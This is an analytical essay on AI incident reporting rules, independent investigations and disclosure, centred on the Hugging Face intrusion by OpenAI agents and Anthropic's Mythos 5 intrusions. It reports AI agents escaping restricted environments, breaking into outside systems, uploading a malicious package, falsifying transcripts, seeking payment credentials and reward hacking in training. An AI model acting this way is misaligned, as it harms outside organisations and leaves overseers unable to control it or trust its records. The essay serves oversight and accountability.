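Congress has not yet required companies to report AI incidents. Delo reports that the AI Incident Reporting Act has stalled there, along with another bill on the oversight of advanced models. CNA describes a proposal to make companies report dangerous behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Senators have also considered a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask companies for evidence that they were taking precautions. This would give the government some access to safety records without waiting for an incident, but it would not replace prompt notice when one occurs.

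Bills that don't pass before the new Congress begins in early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks that mandatory incident reporting to Congress might win support from large majorities in both chambers, though he calls the signs less clear than for some other measures. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and if President Trump vetoed it, overriding the veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House.

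The White House is meanwhile continuing with voluntary arrangements. The accord that six technology companies signed in September commits them to find and fix safety problems, but Delo notes that it neither requires them to notify regulators nor sets a reporting deadline. iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026) reported in early December that the companies had promised to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also want a committee that will assess compliance to meet by 31 January 2027. An auditor could notice an incident that a company failed to report, but the auditor's contract would determine whether the government hears about it.

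Michael told the task force on 12 November that work on national reporting standards was progressing, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. Officials also discussed how to encourage critical infrastructure providers to report attacks without fear of legal consequences. The task force has 120 days to send its recommendations to the president. If that period began when Trump created the task force on 4 October, the recommendations should arrive in early February 2027.

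### Who can see a report after a company files it?

California protects incident reports from public view more strongly than the other regimes' rules might suggest. The statute exempts three kinds of document from the state's Public Records Act: reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of the risks from a developer's internal use of its models, and employee reports made under the law's whistleblower provisions.

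Despite the exemption, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, according to CounselStack's copy of the statute. Before doing so, they must strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, public safety, national security and the developer's cybersecurity. The law doesn't require the developer's consent.

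From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about the incidents it has reviewed. This will be difficult to do well with only a few incidents a year. Readers will probably recognise the company if the office describes a distinctive incident in any detail, but they will learn almost nothing from a count alone. An incident below the threshold, like the one at Hugging Face, needn't appear in the report.

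Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says that New York's Department of Financial Services has discretion to pass incident reports to other government bodies, including the attorney general, who enforces the law. The department's annual public reports start in 2028. The state's general freedom-of-information law lets agencies withhold trade secrets and some records of investigations, but these exceptions wouldn't necessarily cover a whole incident report.

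The EU's AI Act requires the Commission and national authorities to protect trade secrets and other confidential information that developers give them, but these bodies can still use a report to enforce the law. Securities filings have no comparable protection because they are meant to inform investors. However, the SEC lets a company leave out technical details that would impede its response to the incident, and the US attorney general can delay a filing if publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

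Voluntary reports to federal agencies have a less certain status. The Freedom of Information Act exempts confidential commercial information, which could cover much of a developer's report. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 further protects cyber threat information that companies share with the government. A list of network addresses used in an attack fits that law better than an account of why a model deceived its evaluators. In November, CNA noted that the 2015 law was due to expire in December 2026.

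Governments may also want to share incident information. In September, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to create a channel for their countries to report AI incidents to each other. Delo argues that each government must first find a way to get the information from its own companies. Developers will want to know whether the Chinese government could see reports they file with the US government, so the channel's rules should specify which details the US government will remove before sharing a report.

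### What would better rules look like?

GovAI's September policy brief makes seven recommendations to lawmakers in US states and the EU:

1. Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
2. Include incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways of attributing an action to an agent.
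5. Specify which data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours, which limit how a report can be used against the company that makes it, to encourage early and candid reports.
7. Require developers to plan repairs, check that they carry them out, and make sure that the rest of the industry learns the lessons.

The first two recommendations matter most for whether a report is made at all, and the rest affect how much anyone can learn from it. But adding near misses to California's law would not necessarily make the Hugging Face incident reportable. If a near miss means an event that almost became a critical safety incident, officials would have to show that the break-in had come close to injuring someone or causing a catastrophe. The second recommendation has the same problem, because an incident during an evaluation can still fall below the harm threshold.

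Lawmakers could avoid this by basing the reporting trigger on what the agent did, as the federal practices do. A law might require a report whenever an agent gains unauthorised access to an outsider's system or escapes the environment meant to contain it. Such a law would cover the Hugging Face and Medicare portal incidents and Anthropic's three intrusions. The developer could usually tell from its logs whether either event had happened, without waiting for a damage estimate.

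*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues, takes a more favourable view of SB 53, calling it a critical first step. In this approach, companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check those claims. The law is meant to ease what Singer and colleagues call an evidence dilemma, in which acting too early could lock in ineffective rules and acting too late could leave people exposed to serious harm.

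They nevertheless conclude that California must ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also say the state needs a stronger system for evaluating models, and must decide which companies the law should cover and how to sort incident reports by urgency. The Hugging Face case supports the first conclusion, because the state can't check a company's claims against its incidents if the law lets the company withhold most of those incidents.

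Some people involved in the Carnegie report have since joined organisations with a direct interest in its subject. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic, another works at California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has moved to OpenAI. The report discloses these moves. They don't make its conclusions wrong, and a report meant to favour AI developers would be unlikely to call for more reporting to the government.

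### Cost, over-reporting and leaks

California's reporting requirements take little staff time away from containing an incident, since a company could write down the four required items in an hour or so. Companies have more reason to object to the EU Code, whose root-cause analysis takes much longer. But a developer needs that analysis anyway to prevent a repetition, and the Code lets it send a short first report and add to it as the investigation proceeds.

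Duplicate reporting is a bigger problem. A single serious incident could require reports to New York within three days, to the EU within two to fifteen and to California within fifteen, each with its own form. California's law already offers a partial remedy by letting the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules or guidance with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that follows them can then count as complying with the state's reporting duty. If the task force produces a good national form, the states could accept it instead of designing their own.

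Over-reporting is harder to judge because nobody knows how many near misses there are. A Mitiga author writing in TechRadar says four laboratories disclosed roughly 30 unauthorised actions by agents between July and October 2026, and by his own count the true number is probably above 80. Even 80 would be only 20 reports a month. Near misses could be much more numerous, particularly if companies reported every blocked attempt to open a forbidden web page. Spending half an hour on each of 1,000 such reports would take an official 500 hours, about a quarter of a working year. The larger danger is that the official would miss an important report among the trivial ones.

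It would make sense for a company to report an escape or an intrusion within a few days, and to send a quarterly summary of near misses that gives the number of each kind, the controls that stopped them and any unusual examples. A company that was unsure how to classify an event could report it briefly and let officials decide. Matias and Zhang also recommend infrastructure that makes reporting less burdensome, because they think New York's law gives some companies an incentive to avoid reporting.

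The best reason to limit what a report contains is that it could leak. A government database of agent incidents, like a central collection of AI flaws, would be valuable to attackers, and each additional agency that receives a copy adds to the risk. But the first report to a government rarely needs to include credentials, the details of a flaw or the names of outsiders who have asked for privacy. The developer can report the model, the kind of system the agent reached, the dates and whether the activity has stopped, and confirm that it has told the vendor and affected outsiders. If officials need the logs, they can inspect them on the developer's premises or receive a redacted copy. The developer can send the details of an unpatched flaw to the vendor through coordinated disclosure.

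## How much should independent investigators see, and who edits their report?

Governments, vendors and affected outsiders mostly depend on the operator's own account of an incident. Independent investigators can check that account, but usually only as far as the operator lets them. After the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, OpenAI let three outsiders work at its offices for a total of six days. They were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, both METR employees, and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood Research's chief scientist. Platformer called the arrangement voluntary and noted that OpenAI did not have to publish so much detail. According to Fortune (2026), the investigators published 91 pages about the agents' behaviour on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own 37-page report.

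METR took no fee, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyse the data. OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts and the contents of the agents' main message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators could request more data but could not search OpenAI's systems themselves. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers.

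### Seven questions and eighteen days

OpenAI set the investigation period as 26 June to 13 July. It said it chose these dates because a model first gained administrator access to Artifactory on 26 June and the agents made their last meaningful attack on Hugging Face on 13 July. But nearly all the transcripts dated from 7 July or later.

On 29 July, the two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, whether they collaborated, and whether ExploitGym contributed to their behaviour. OpenAI asked for the last question. The request was reasonable because many of the test's tasks were impossible, but this was also the question most likely to shift some of the blame away from OpenAI.

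The agreement excluded questions about how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs. METR could therefore explain why agents joined the attack, but not why on-call staff had let a test run continue on 27 June.

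METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no mandate to confirm its contents. Most of what the public knows about the company's decisions, including the alerts and the triage, still depends on OpenAI's own account.

### What changed over three visits

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit, from the evening of 29 July to the evening of 31 July. The investigators started with about 80 transcripts and 150,000 entries from the message board. They asked for more, and OpenAI provided about 200 further transcripts and all 1.2 million entries, though the full set of entries arrived late on the last day. In its first draft, METR said it could not draw confident conclusions.

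On 3 August, METR proposed a much broader set of data. It also offered to continue with what it had if it could describe the gaps. OpenAI chose the second, faster option and invited the investigators back on 5 and 6 August to clarify how it had put the existing data together.

During that second visit, the investigators tested how complete the data was. They took 15 messages about the attack and searched their transcripts for the agents that had written them, but found only three. OpenAI searched more carefully and found six. It then repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI deserves credit for running the larger test, which made the problem much harder to dismiss as bad luck.

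OpenAI had selected those transcripts by searching for signs of particular steps in the intrusion. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, it simply searched for any ExploitGym run that mentioned the message board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, some of which METR already had. METR could now trace 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact action that posted them.

The investigators learned only on this last visit that agents had falsified some of their transcripts, which an earlier search for deception had missed. If OpenAI had ended the investigation on 6 August, METR would have published a report based on less than a third of the activity and without one of its most important findings.

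Investigators should therefore choose the search that selects their evidence, or at least know exactly what it was, and be able to test the results for gaps. The number of transcripts is a poor guide to completeness, since a set of 285 can still omit 70% of the activity.

### What could OpenAI remove?

OpenAI agreed at the start that the investigators could describe the broad scope and terms of their work. It could redact anything else that was not already public. It gave four rounds of feedback on drafts between 2 and 24 August, and in response the investigators also changed the text's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone.

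The private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages from the agents' chains of thought. OpenAI limited the public version to thirty, citing intellectual property. The investigators paraphrased others, marking the paraphrases with curly brackets and uncertain meanings with angle brackets. They left out at least one passage because it was not among the thirty and they did not understand it well enough to paraphrase it. Readers can't judge an omitted passage for themselves, which matters because so much of the evidence about motive is ambiguous.

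The report begins with a redaction summary statement, in which the investigators say that, except where the text notes a redaction, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". When OpenAI wanted to remove something, the two sides tried to agree on a description of the gap. If they had failed to agree about an important redaction, the investigators would have used the statement to tell readers that something important was missing, but not what. This gave OpenAI a reason to accept a description in the text.

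The statement is useful, but it covers less than a hurried reader might think:

- It applies to the investigators' conclusions, so OpenAI could have removed facts that matter to other questions, such as whether its monitoring was adequate.
- It covers only what the investigators saw. They could not judge the importance of records that OpenAI never gave them.
- It doesn't cover changes of tone or emphasis, which are not redactions.
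- It makes an exception for redactions noted in the text, and some of these may matter a great deal. One removed context about how OpenAI had trained and used the unreleased research model.

Even a marked redaction can make a finding hard to check. METR calculated that resets of the agents' software containers had erased 7.5% of the agents' running time after they found the message board. METR considered this figure too high and estimated the lost activity at 3% to 4%, but OpenAI redacted the reasons for the lower estimate. The test with 100 messages provides a check that doesn't depend on those reasons.

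METR also disclosed that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, a pressure that no redaction rule would remove. The investigators worried that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. They wrote that these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but that they stood by their substantive conclusions.

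I find the admission more reassuring than silence, though readers still can't tell which passages would otherwise have been blunter. Publishing a list of the changes a company asked for, with confidential details removed, would help, as would filing each draft with a third party that both sides trust.

### Was it independent?

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that the August investigation was "not exactly a complete study" because the investigators spent little time on site and relied on AI agents to analyse the logs. It quotes Greenblatt, who wrote that the agents' output was often "missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

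More time would have helped the investigators check the AI agents' work, but they would still have needed the agents. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Even at an average of one million tokens each, or about 750,000 words, three people reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would have needed more than ten working years to read them all.

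The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as the analyst is easier to criticise, because it had taken part in the attack. The investigators found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no specific case of it lying to them but were not confident that they would have noticed one. A model from another developer could have repeated the most important searches, but OpenAI would have had to either let a competitor's model read its confidential transcripts or install an open-weight model on its own machines.

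Other critics object mainly to the investigation's scope and to OpenAI's control. The agents had been escaping their restrictions since May, and they compromised more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not properly examine either period. OpenAI could also remove text and refuse to invite METR next time. These critics think nobody should call the result independent.

I think that objection goes too far for the findings about the agents. The report describes about 700 agents joining an attack that many of them recognised was out of scope. The investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a human, and no agent alerted one. OpenAI had little reason to want this published, but it allowed it. The objection is much stronger for OpenAI's own conduct, because the terms kept the investigators from examining it.

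METR replies that bringing outsiders in early is valuable, and that OpenAI's openness with data and answers sets an excellent precedent. Later events partly support this. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and a Redwood employee had spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new vulnerabilities. In November, OpenAI signed METR up for further work. But by then OpenAI was under political pressure and had promised outside assessments in the White House accord, so the August investigation may have done little to bring about this later work.

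### What would a root-cause investigation need?

On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR published its own list of what investigators need. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises the access METR wanted for a thorough investigation.

Investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce its behaviour in similar situations. They could then change one condition at a time, such as giving the agents only solvable tasks or removing the message board, and see whether the agents still tried to cheat. In August, the investigators could use GPT-5.6 Sol but not the unreleased model behind most of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted that model and said that its own researchers couldn't use it either. This is a sensible precaution with a model that has just attacked another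 company, but as long as OpenAI keeps the encrypted copy, it could let investigators run the model later in a properly isolated environment.

Investigators also need to interview staff and to have complete transcripts or access to the environments where the incident happened. The August investigation came closest to meeting these conditions, but only for the agreed dates and questions.

The largest gap was in training data. METR wants investigators to be able to search it with AI classifiers, which sort material by written instructions. They could then count how often a model had cheated or evaded restrictions in training, and see whether it was rewarded for doing so. OpenAI says its own review found that cheating grew more common during training, but METR could not check this in August.

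For a deeper investigation, METR suggests ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model behaves. If a model trained without a group of impossible tasks didn't look for ways to cheat, those tasks would be a likely cause of the cheating. Repeating a large training run could be extremely expensive, so investigators would probably have to use smaller models or repeat only the last part of training. A negative result from a smaller model would be hard to interpret, since the behaviour might appear only in larger ones.

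METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner. That is a fair defence of August's limited scope, provided somebody later carries out the full investigation.

### Advisers hired by lawyers, and investigators with legal powers

A company can instead hire technical experts through its lawyers. These experts may see more than METR did, because the lawyers want to find the most damaging facts before an opponent does. But the company normally decides whether to share the results, and it may keep them private partly to protect legal privilege. In 2024, OpenAI published only a summary of a law firm's review of the events around its board's firing of chief executive Sam Altman. This arrangement can help an operator repair its systems, but the public gains little from it.

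Outsiders can also review the company's own report, as METR (2026) did for Anthropic's assessment of the risk that its Claude Opus 4.6 model would commit sabotage. Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy, and METR published its opinion of both the argument and the redactions. A similar review of OpenAI's August report would have filled a large gap by having someone outside the company compare its account of the alerts and triage with the original records.

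Government investigators can demand records that a company would rather not provide. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* mentions that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI developers. The FTC can require companies to produce documents and testimony, and can ask a court to enforce the demand. A company under investigation doesn't choose the investigators or edit their findings.

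California sued OpenAI in November. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face incident as one of 80 that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit could give the state access to the records of staff decisions that METR's terms excluded.

Legal powers have drawbacks too. Employees may speak less freely to someone who could penalise their company, privileged material can remain off limits, and an investigation may take years. An agency looking for a violation may also publish nothing if it doesn't find one. Air-accident investigators avoid some of these problems because their job is to explain an accident rather than punish anyone. No American agency yet does this for AI agents.

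### Have the companies kept their promise to embed evaluators?

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside an AI company for an extended period, with access comparable to an employee's. They could follow a model through training and see problems before an incident, rather than arrive afterwards and ask for logs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay in September 2026, and Anthropic pledged to do it. In response, Altman promised on 12 September that OpenAI would do the same.

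Anthropic's awkward first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide points out that Anthropic would pay Accenture directly and that the two companies already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess.

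In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees much broader access. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters story, says that Anthropic and OpenAI had both earlier sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on and gave up any veto over METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can still require redactions in narrowly defined categories, but METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing what it covers.

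OpenAI announced its programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose METR and three AI research organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against their developers and whether the company would detect it. The table compares Apollo's terms with METR's at each company.

| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, August | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo at OpenAI, from November |
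|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people for six days | Six people | Six people for four months |
| Access | Data supplied by OpenAI, but not the main model involved | Roughly the same systems as Anthropic's risk teams, except customer data, privileged information and model architecture | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring records |
| Staff | Nine researchers, at the investigators' request | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Staff whom OpenAI has approved, with a process for requesting others |
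| Company's control of the text | Could redact any non-public information | Can redact narrow categories, and METR can object publicly | Can request redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable |

Anthropic's terms with METR come close to its promise. The main exception for root-cause work is model architecture, which could matter if a model's design contributed to its behaviour. UA.News' *Anthropic grants METR employee-level access* reports that Anthropic compared the arrangement to the permanent inspectors that regulators place in large banks. The comparison is too generous to Anthropic, because a bank can't choose its inspectors or ask them to leave.

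Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights than METR. Anthropic is setting up three tiers, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the lowest tier, including SecureBio, a nonprofit that reviews biological risks, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes OpenAI's programme as much more restrictive than what Altman promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before they discuss anything of substance. An employee who wanted to report a problem discreetly would therefore have good reason not to approach Apollo.

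Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. This guards against publishing an employee's mistake as fact. But if an engineer told Apollo that staff had ignored an alert, Apollo would need to find the alert and the triage note, or ask OpenAI to confirm its own failure. If OpenAI refused, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Mowshowitz praises the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

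The other three agreements are with Transluce, Goodfire and METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for deception and similar behaviour. Goodfire will work mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will also publish findings. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, but Mother Jones found a footnote in which OpenAI says the scope is narrower than METR proposed. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

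Apollo's four months will probably last until about March 2027, so it is too early to judge what these evaluators will be able to publish. METR is also investigating Anthropic's intrusions into outside organisations, according to Tom's Guide, but METR's list of publications up to 5 November includes no report on them. None of the four assessments that OpenAI announced is specifically about the Hugging Face incident. No independent investigator has yet been assigned to examine how training produced agents that would attack another company, a question METR had to leave out in August.

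## What should be published or shared with other developers?

An operator that publishes quickly may have to correct itself later. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described its models' intrusions into three organisations as "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions. Anthropic thought the models had mistaken real companies for parts of a simulation, because the prompts had told them they had no internet access.

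On 9 September, Anthropic revised this view in a much longer assessment. It now thought the models had reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that they were on the real internet, and had been reckless, willing to risk harm to finish a task. It said it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly, but should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what the models had written. It still believes that none of the incidents would have happened in a properly sealed environment.

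The new explanation matters because a developer can fix an operational failure by sealing the test environment, but a reckless model may misbehave elsewhere. Anthropic tested Mythos 5, the model that had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI (the public repository of Python software), on simulated coding and data tasks unrelated to hacking. The model tried to escape its restricted environment in about 60% of runs.

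Two experiments undermined the July explanation most. In the first, Anthropic showed separate copies of Mythos 5, one at a time, the results that the model had received from its tools during the incident. The copies judged 79% of these results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such signs only three times in almost 1,900 actions.

In the second, Anthropic reran the model from just before it committed to uploading the package, adding evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but it went ahead about as often as before, roughly 45% of the time. It abandoned its original route only after receiving an explicit message that the host was live on the public internet. A mistaken belief can't fully explain this behaviour, although the edited evidence was artificial and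 AI graders scored most of the results.

In July, Anthropic took some comfort from its newest model having stopped attacking once it realised that its target was real, but the model usually carried on when Anthropic later reran parts of that incident. Anthropic also now believes that all 15 machines that installed the malicious package belonged to security companies checking new software for threats, so the harm looks smaller than it first did.

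### What could outsiders have checked?

Outsiders could question the July explanation without seeing any logs. In a 10 August letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, 22 members of Congress pointed out that the published evidence for the models' beliefs seemed to consist of the models' reasoning. They cited Anthropic's own research on how unreliable such reasoning can be and asked if the company had run any other kind of test. A month later, Anthropic conceded the point.

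Another case cast doubt on the July explanation. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of its tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access. An accidental connection therefore could not have caused that incident.

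With the Mythos 5 transcript, readers could have seen the model write at action 81 that a registration page "smells like the REAL internet", then talk itself out of this at action 82. They could also have shown the tool results to other people or another model and made a comparison much like Anthropic's first experiment. But they would have needed access to the model to rerun the incident under different conditions, and to its internal workings to look for unwritten beliefs. The transcripts alone would have exposed the weak inference about Mythos 5, but could not have shown that the newest model's decision to stop was partly luck.

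Publishing the evidence behind the July account would not have revealed the fourth intrusion either, because Anthropic's first search missed the relevant transcripts. The company found them in August, when collecting records for METR, an independent investigator, led it to check which files it had.

On 30 July, Anthropic promised to publish the Mythos 5 transcript within a week. It announced the release in its September assessment, apparently about a month late.

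### What did Congress ask for, and what did it get?

The 22 members asked Anthropic to publish the incident logs and answer 17 questions by 24 August. Among other things, they wanted:

- a full timeline of each incident
- the task prompts, the scoring incentives and the models' reasoning
- an account of how Claude had tried to get money to complete its task
- the number of times in the past year that a model in internal use had acted outside its permitted environment, and how many of these events Anthropic had disclosed
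- the rules for telling the company's leaders, affected parties, governments and other developers about an incident

Anthropic replied on the day of the deadline but did not release the logs. It confirmed that the earliest of the three intrusions had gone unnoticed for about three months, and said that the safeguards on its public models would have prevented the behaviour. It also mentioned follow-up experiments but said little about their results.

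In a second letter, dated 2 September, the Office of Rep. Casar called this insufficient and said that Anthropic had not fully answered most of the questions. Casar put the most stress on Anthropic's failure to say how many times models had acted outside their permitted environments. He also objected that nobody outside Anthropic could test its claim about safeguards without the logs. His letter does not mention any reason Anthropic gave for refusing to release them. The company's public explanation in July was that it needed to protect the affected organisations. That is a good reason to remove their names from a log, but it doesn't explain why the company left out a count of incidents.

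OpenAI received similar questions and replied on 31 August, pointing to its own publications and those of METR, Redwood, Hugging Face and JFrog. Casar (2026) answered that giving "hand-picked investigators six days of supervised access is not public release". He also complained that OpenAI had not said what happened to the credentials and data its agents took, or named any government agency it had told about the incident.

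Anthropic's September assessment filled some of the gaps. It gave the results of the experiments and explained that Mythos 5 had tried to use credentials for payment processors and had searched for cryptocurrency. It also reported that a scan of 481 million transcripts had found no other cases "of similar or worse severity". Casar's question was broader, covering any action outside a model's permitted environment. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that in October Anthropic disclosed the false police tip and the visa forms, which the company considers less serious than the intrusions. Casar had asked both companies for full answers by 15 September, but it is unclear whether either sent him any.

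Casar's party was in the House minority, so he could ask for records but not compel anyone to produce them. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Urge Johnson to Hold Hearings With AI CEOs* reports that 19 Democrats also asked the Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, to arrange hearings with the heads of both companies.

Senators from both parties also questioned OpenAI in September. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation of OpenAI and complained that it had "redacted many important details", the Deccan Chronicle reported. He demanded documents and answers to 16 questions by 1 October, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, asked about OpenAI's restrictions on independent investigators, among other matters, and set a deadline of 24 September, according to TechSpot. In Scripps News' *Senators from both parties question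 OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, an OpenAI spokesperson responded to the senators by citing the company's "detailed report".

Congress can also examine records without making them public. In July, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) asked OpenAI for a briefing. Senator Chris Van Hollen later asked it to give federal cybersecurity agencies the information they would need to assess its models. In a 2025 inquiry into chatbots, Senator Josh Hawley invited companies to discuss a confidentiality agreement for proprietary material (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies*). Such an agreement could let congressional staff read the logs in full, though the public would have to rely on what the staff reported.

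### When is an operator right to withhold something?

Most reasons for withholding a log apply only to particular lines. An operator should be able to give the reason for each passage it removes and say when that reason will no longer apply.

Details of an attack need protection if they would help someone attack a system that is still vulnerable and are not easy to find elsewhere. Anthropic's models exploited well-known weaknesses such as poor passwords, so their techniques need little protection. The name of an organisation that hasn't yet changed its passwords is much more sensitive.

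This reason for secrecy usually ends once the people at risk have had time to make repairs. In October, for example, a security start-up called Cathedral told Anthropic that it had got into some of the company's sales, personnel and IT systems through flaws in widely used business software. Inc. Russia, relaying a Washington Post report, says the vendors' names remain secret for security reasons, which makes sense while their other customers are exposed. Anthropic put the software back into service only after the vendors confirmed their repairs, so the reason for secrecy should disappear once other customers have the same fixes. The reason lasts longer for a technique that works against many models or monitors, because no single patch will stop it.

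For personal data, the operator should ask whether readers need to know who someone is to understand the incident, which they almost never do. In one Anthropic incident, the model reached several hundred rows of a company's production data. Readers need to know roughly how many rows there were and what kind of data they held, but not the contents. This reason for withholding data still applies once the system is safe again, because the people in the database still have a right to privacy. It rarely justifies withholding a whole transcript, because the operator can replace each name with a consistent label. Somebody should then check that the remaining details don't identify anyone.

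If a record contains another company's secrets, the operator should show that company the relevant passages and ask what it objects to. The company's name may need protection only until it has repaired its systems, while its source code or customer list may need protection for years. In July, Anthropic said it would work to release its other transcripts when it could, but set no date or condition. In September, it released one transcript, although the four incidents involved seven runs. A condition such as "30 days after the organisation confirms that its systems are secure" would have let readers hold Anthropic to its promise.

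Outsiders find it hardest to assess an operator's claim that a passage should be withheld to protect its own secrets. The operator should have to show that a competitor could make real use of the passage and that removing it would not hide a cause of the incident. For example, Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it gave its agents, although ExploitGym supplies standard prompts that a developer can use as they are or adapt. If OpenAI used a standard prompt, it had little to protect, and if it adapted one, the changes might help explain what the agents did.

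Anthropic's publications suggest that companies can reveal more about training than they often do. In its August post, it disclosed that it had undone three days of training on one model after noticing signs of reward hacking (earning rewards without doing the task properly). It also admitted that some training runs had accidentally used the model's chain of thought, and that in the spring it had flagged more than 10% of its training environments for problems. A competitor couldn't learn how to build Claude from any of this. An operator may be tempted to treat embarrassing information as a trade secret, but being embarrassing doesn't make it one. Technical secrets also lose value as models age, so an operator should review old redactions even if it can't set an expiry date in advance.

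An open investigation justifies delay if publishing now would cause a specific harm, such as influencing employees who have not yet given their accounts. The risk of error is a weaker reason. Most of Anthropic's July description of the models' actions held up, and its main mistake was deciding too early why they had acted that way. An operator can publish the events and say the cause is not yet known. Anthropic did roughly this on 31 August, when it named two suspected faults in its models and listed the questions it had not yet answered.

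This ground should always expire, and the operator needs to say when. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents initially runs for eight weeks, and the two sides can extend it. If Anthropic promised more records "when the investigation ends", readers would not know when to expect them.

### What can a reader verify?

| Form of publication | What a reader can verify | What a reader must take on trust |
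|---|---|---|
| Technical report | That the account is consistent with itself and with what vendors and affected outsiders have published | That the logs support it and that the operator left out nothing important |
| Sampled or redacted transcripts | What the agents did and wrote in those runs, in order and in context | That the other runs were similar and that the redactions hide nothing important |
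| Aggregate counts | The arithmetic, and the trend if the definitions stay the same | How the operator classified each case, and how many cases its search missed |
| Entry in a public incident database | That somebody reported the event, and where | Nearly everything about what happened and why |

Technical reports are most useful when both sides of an incident publish one. OpenAI's report on the July intrusion is almost entirely text. Hugging Face's report, published four weeks earlier, is a few pages shorter but includes code and evidence from its own systems. Readers can compare the two reports on the events both cover, but they have no second account to compare for OpenAI's internal decisions.

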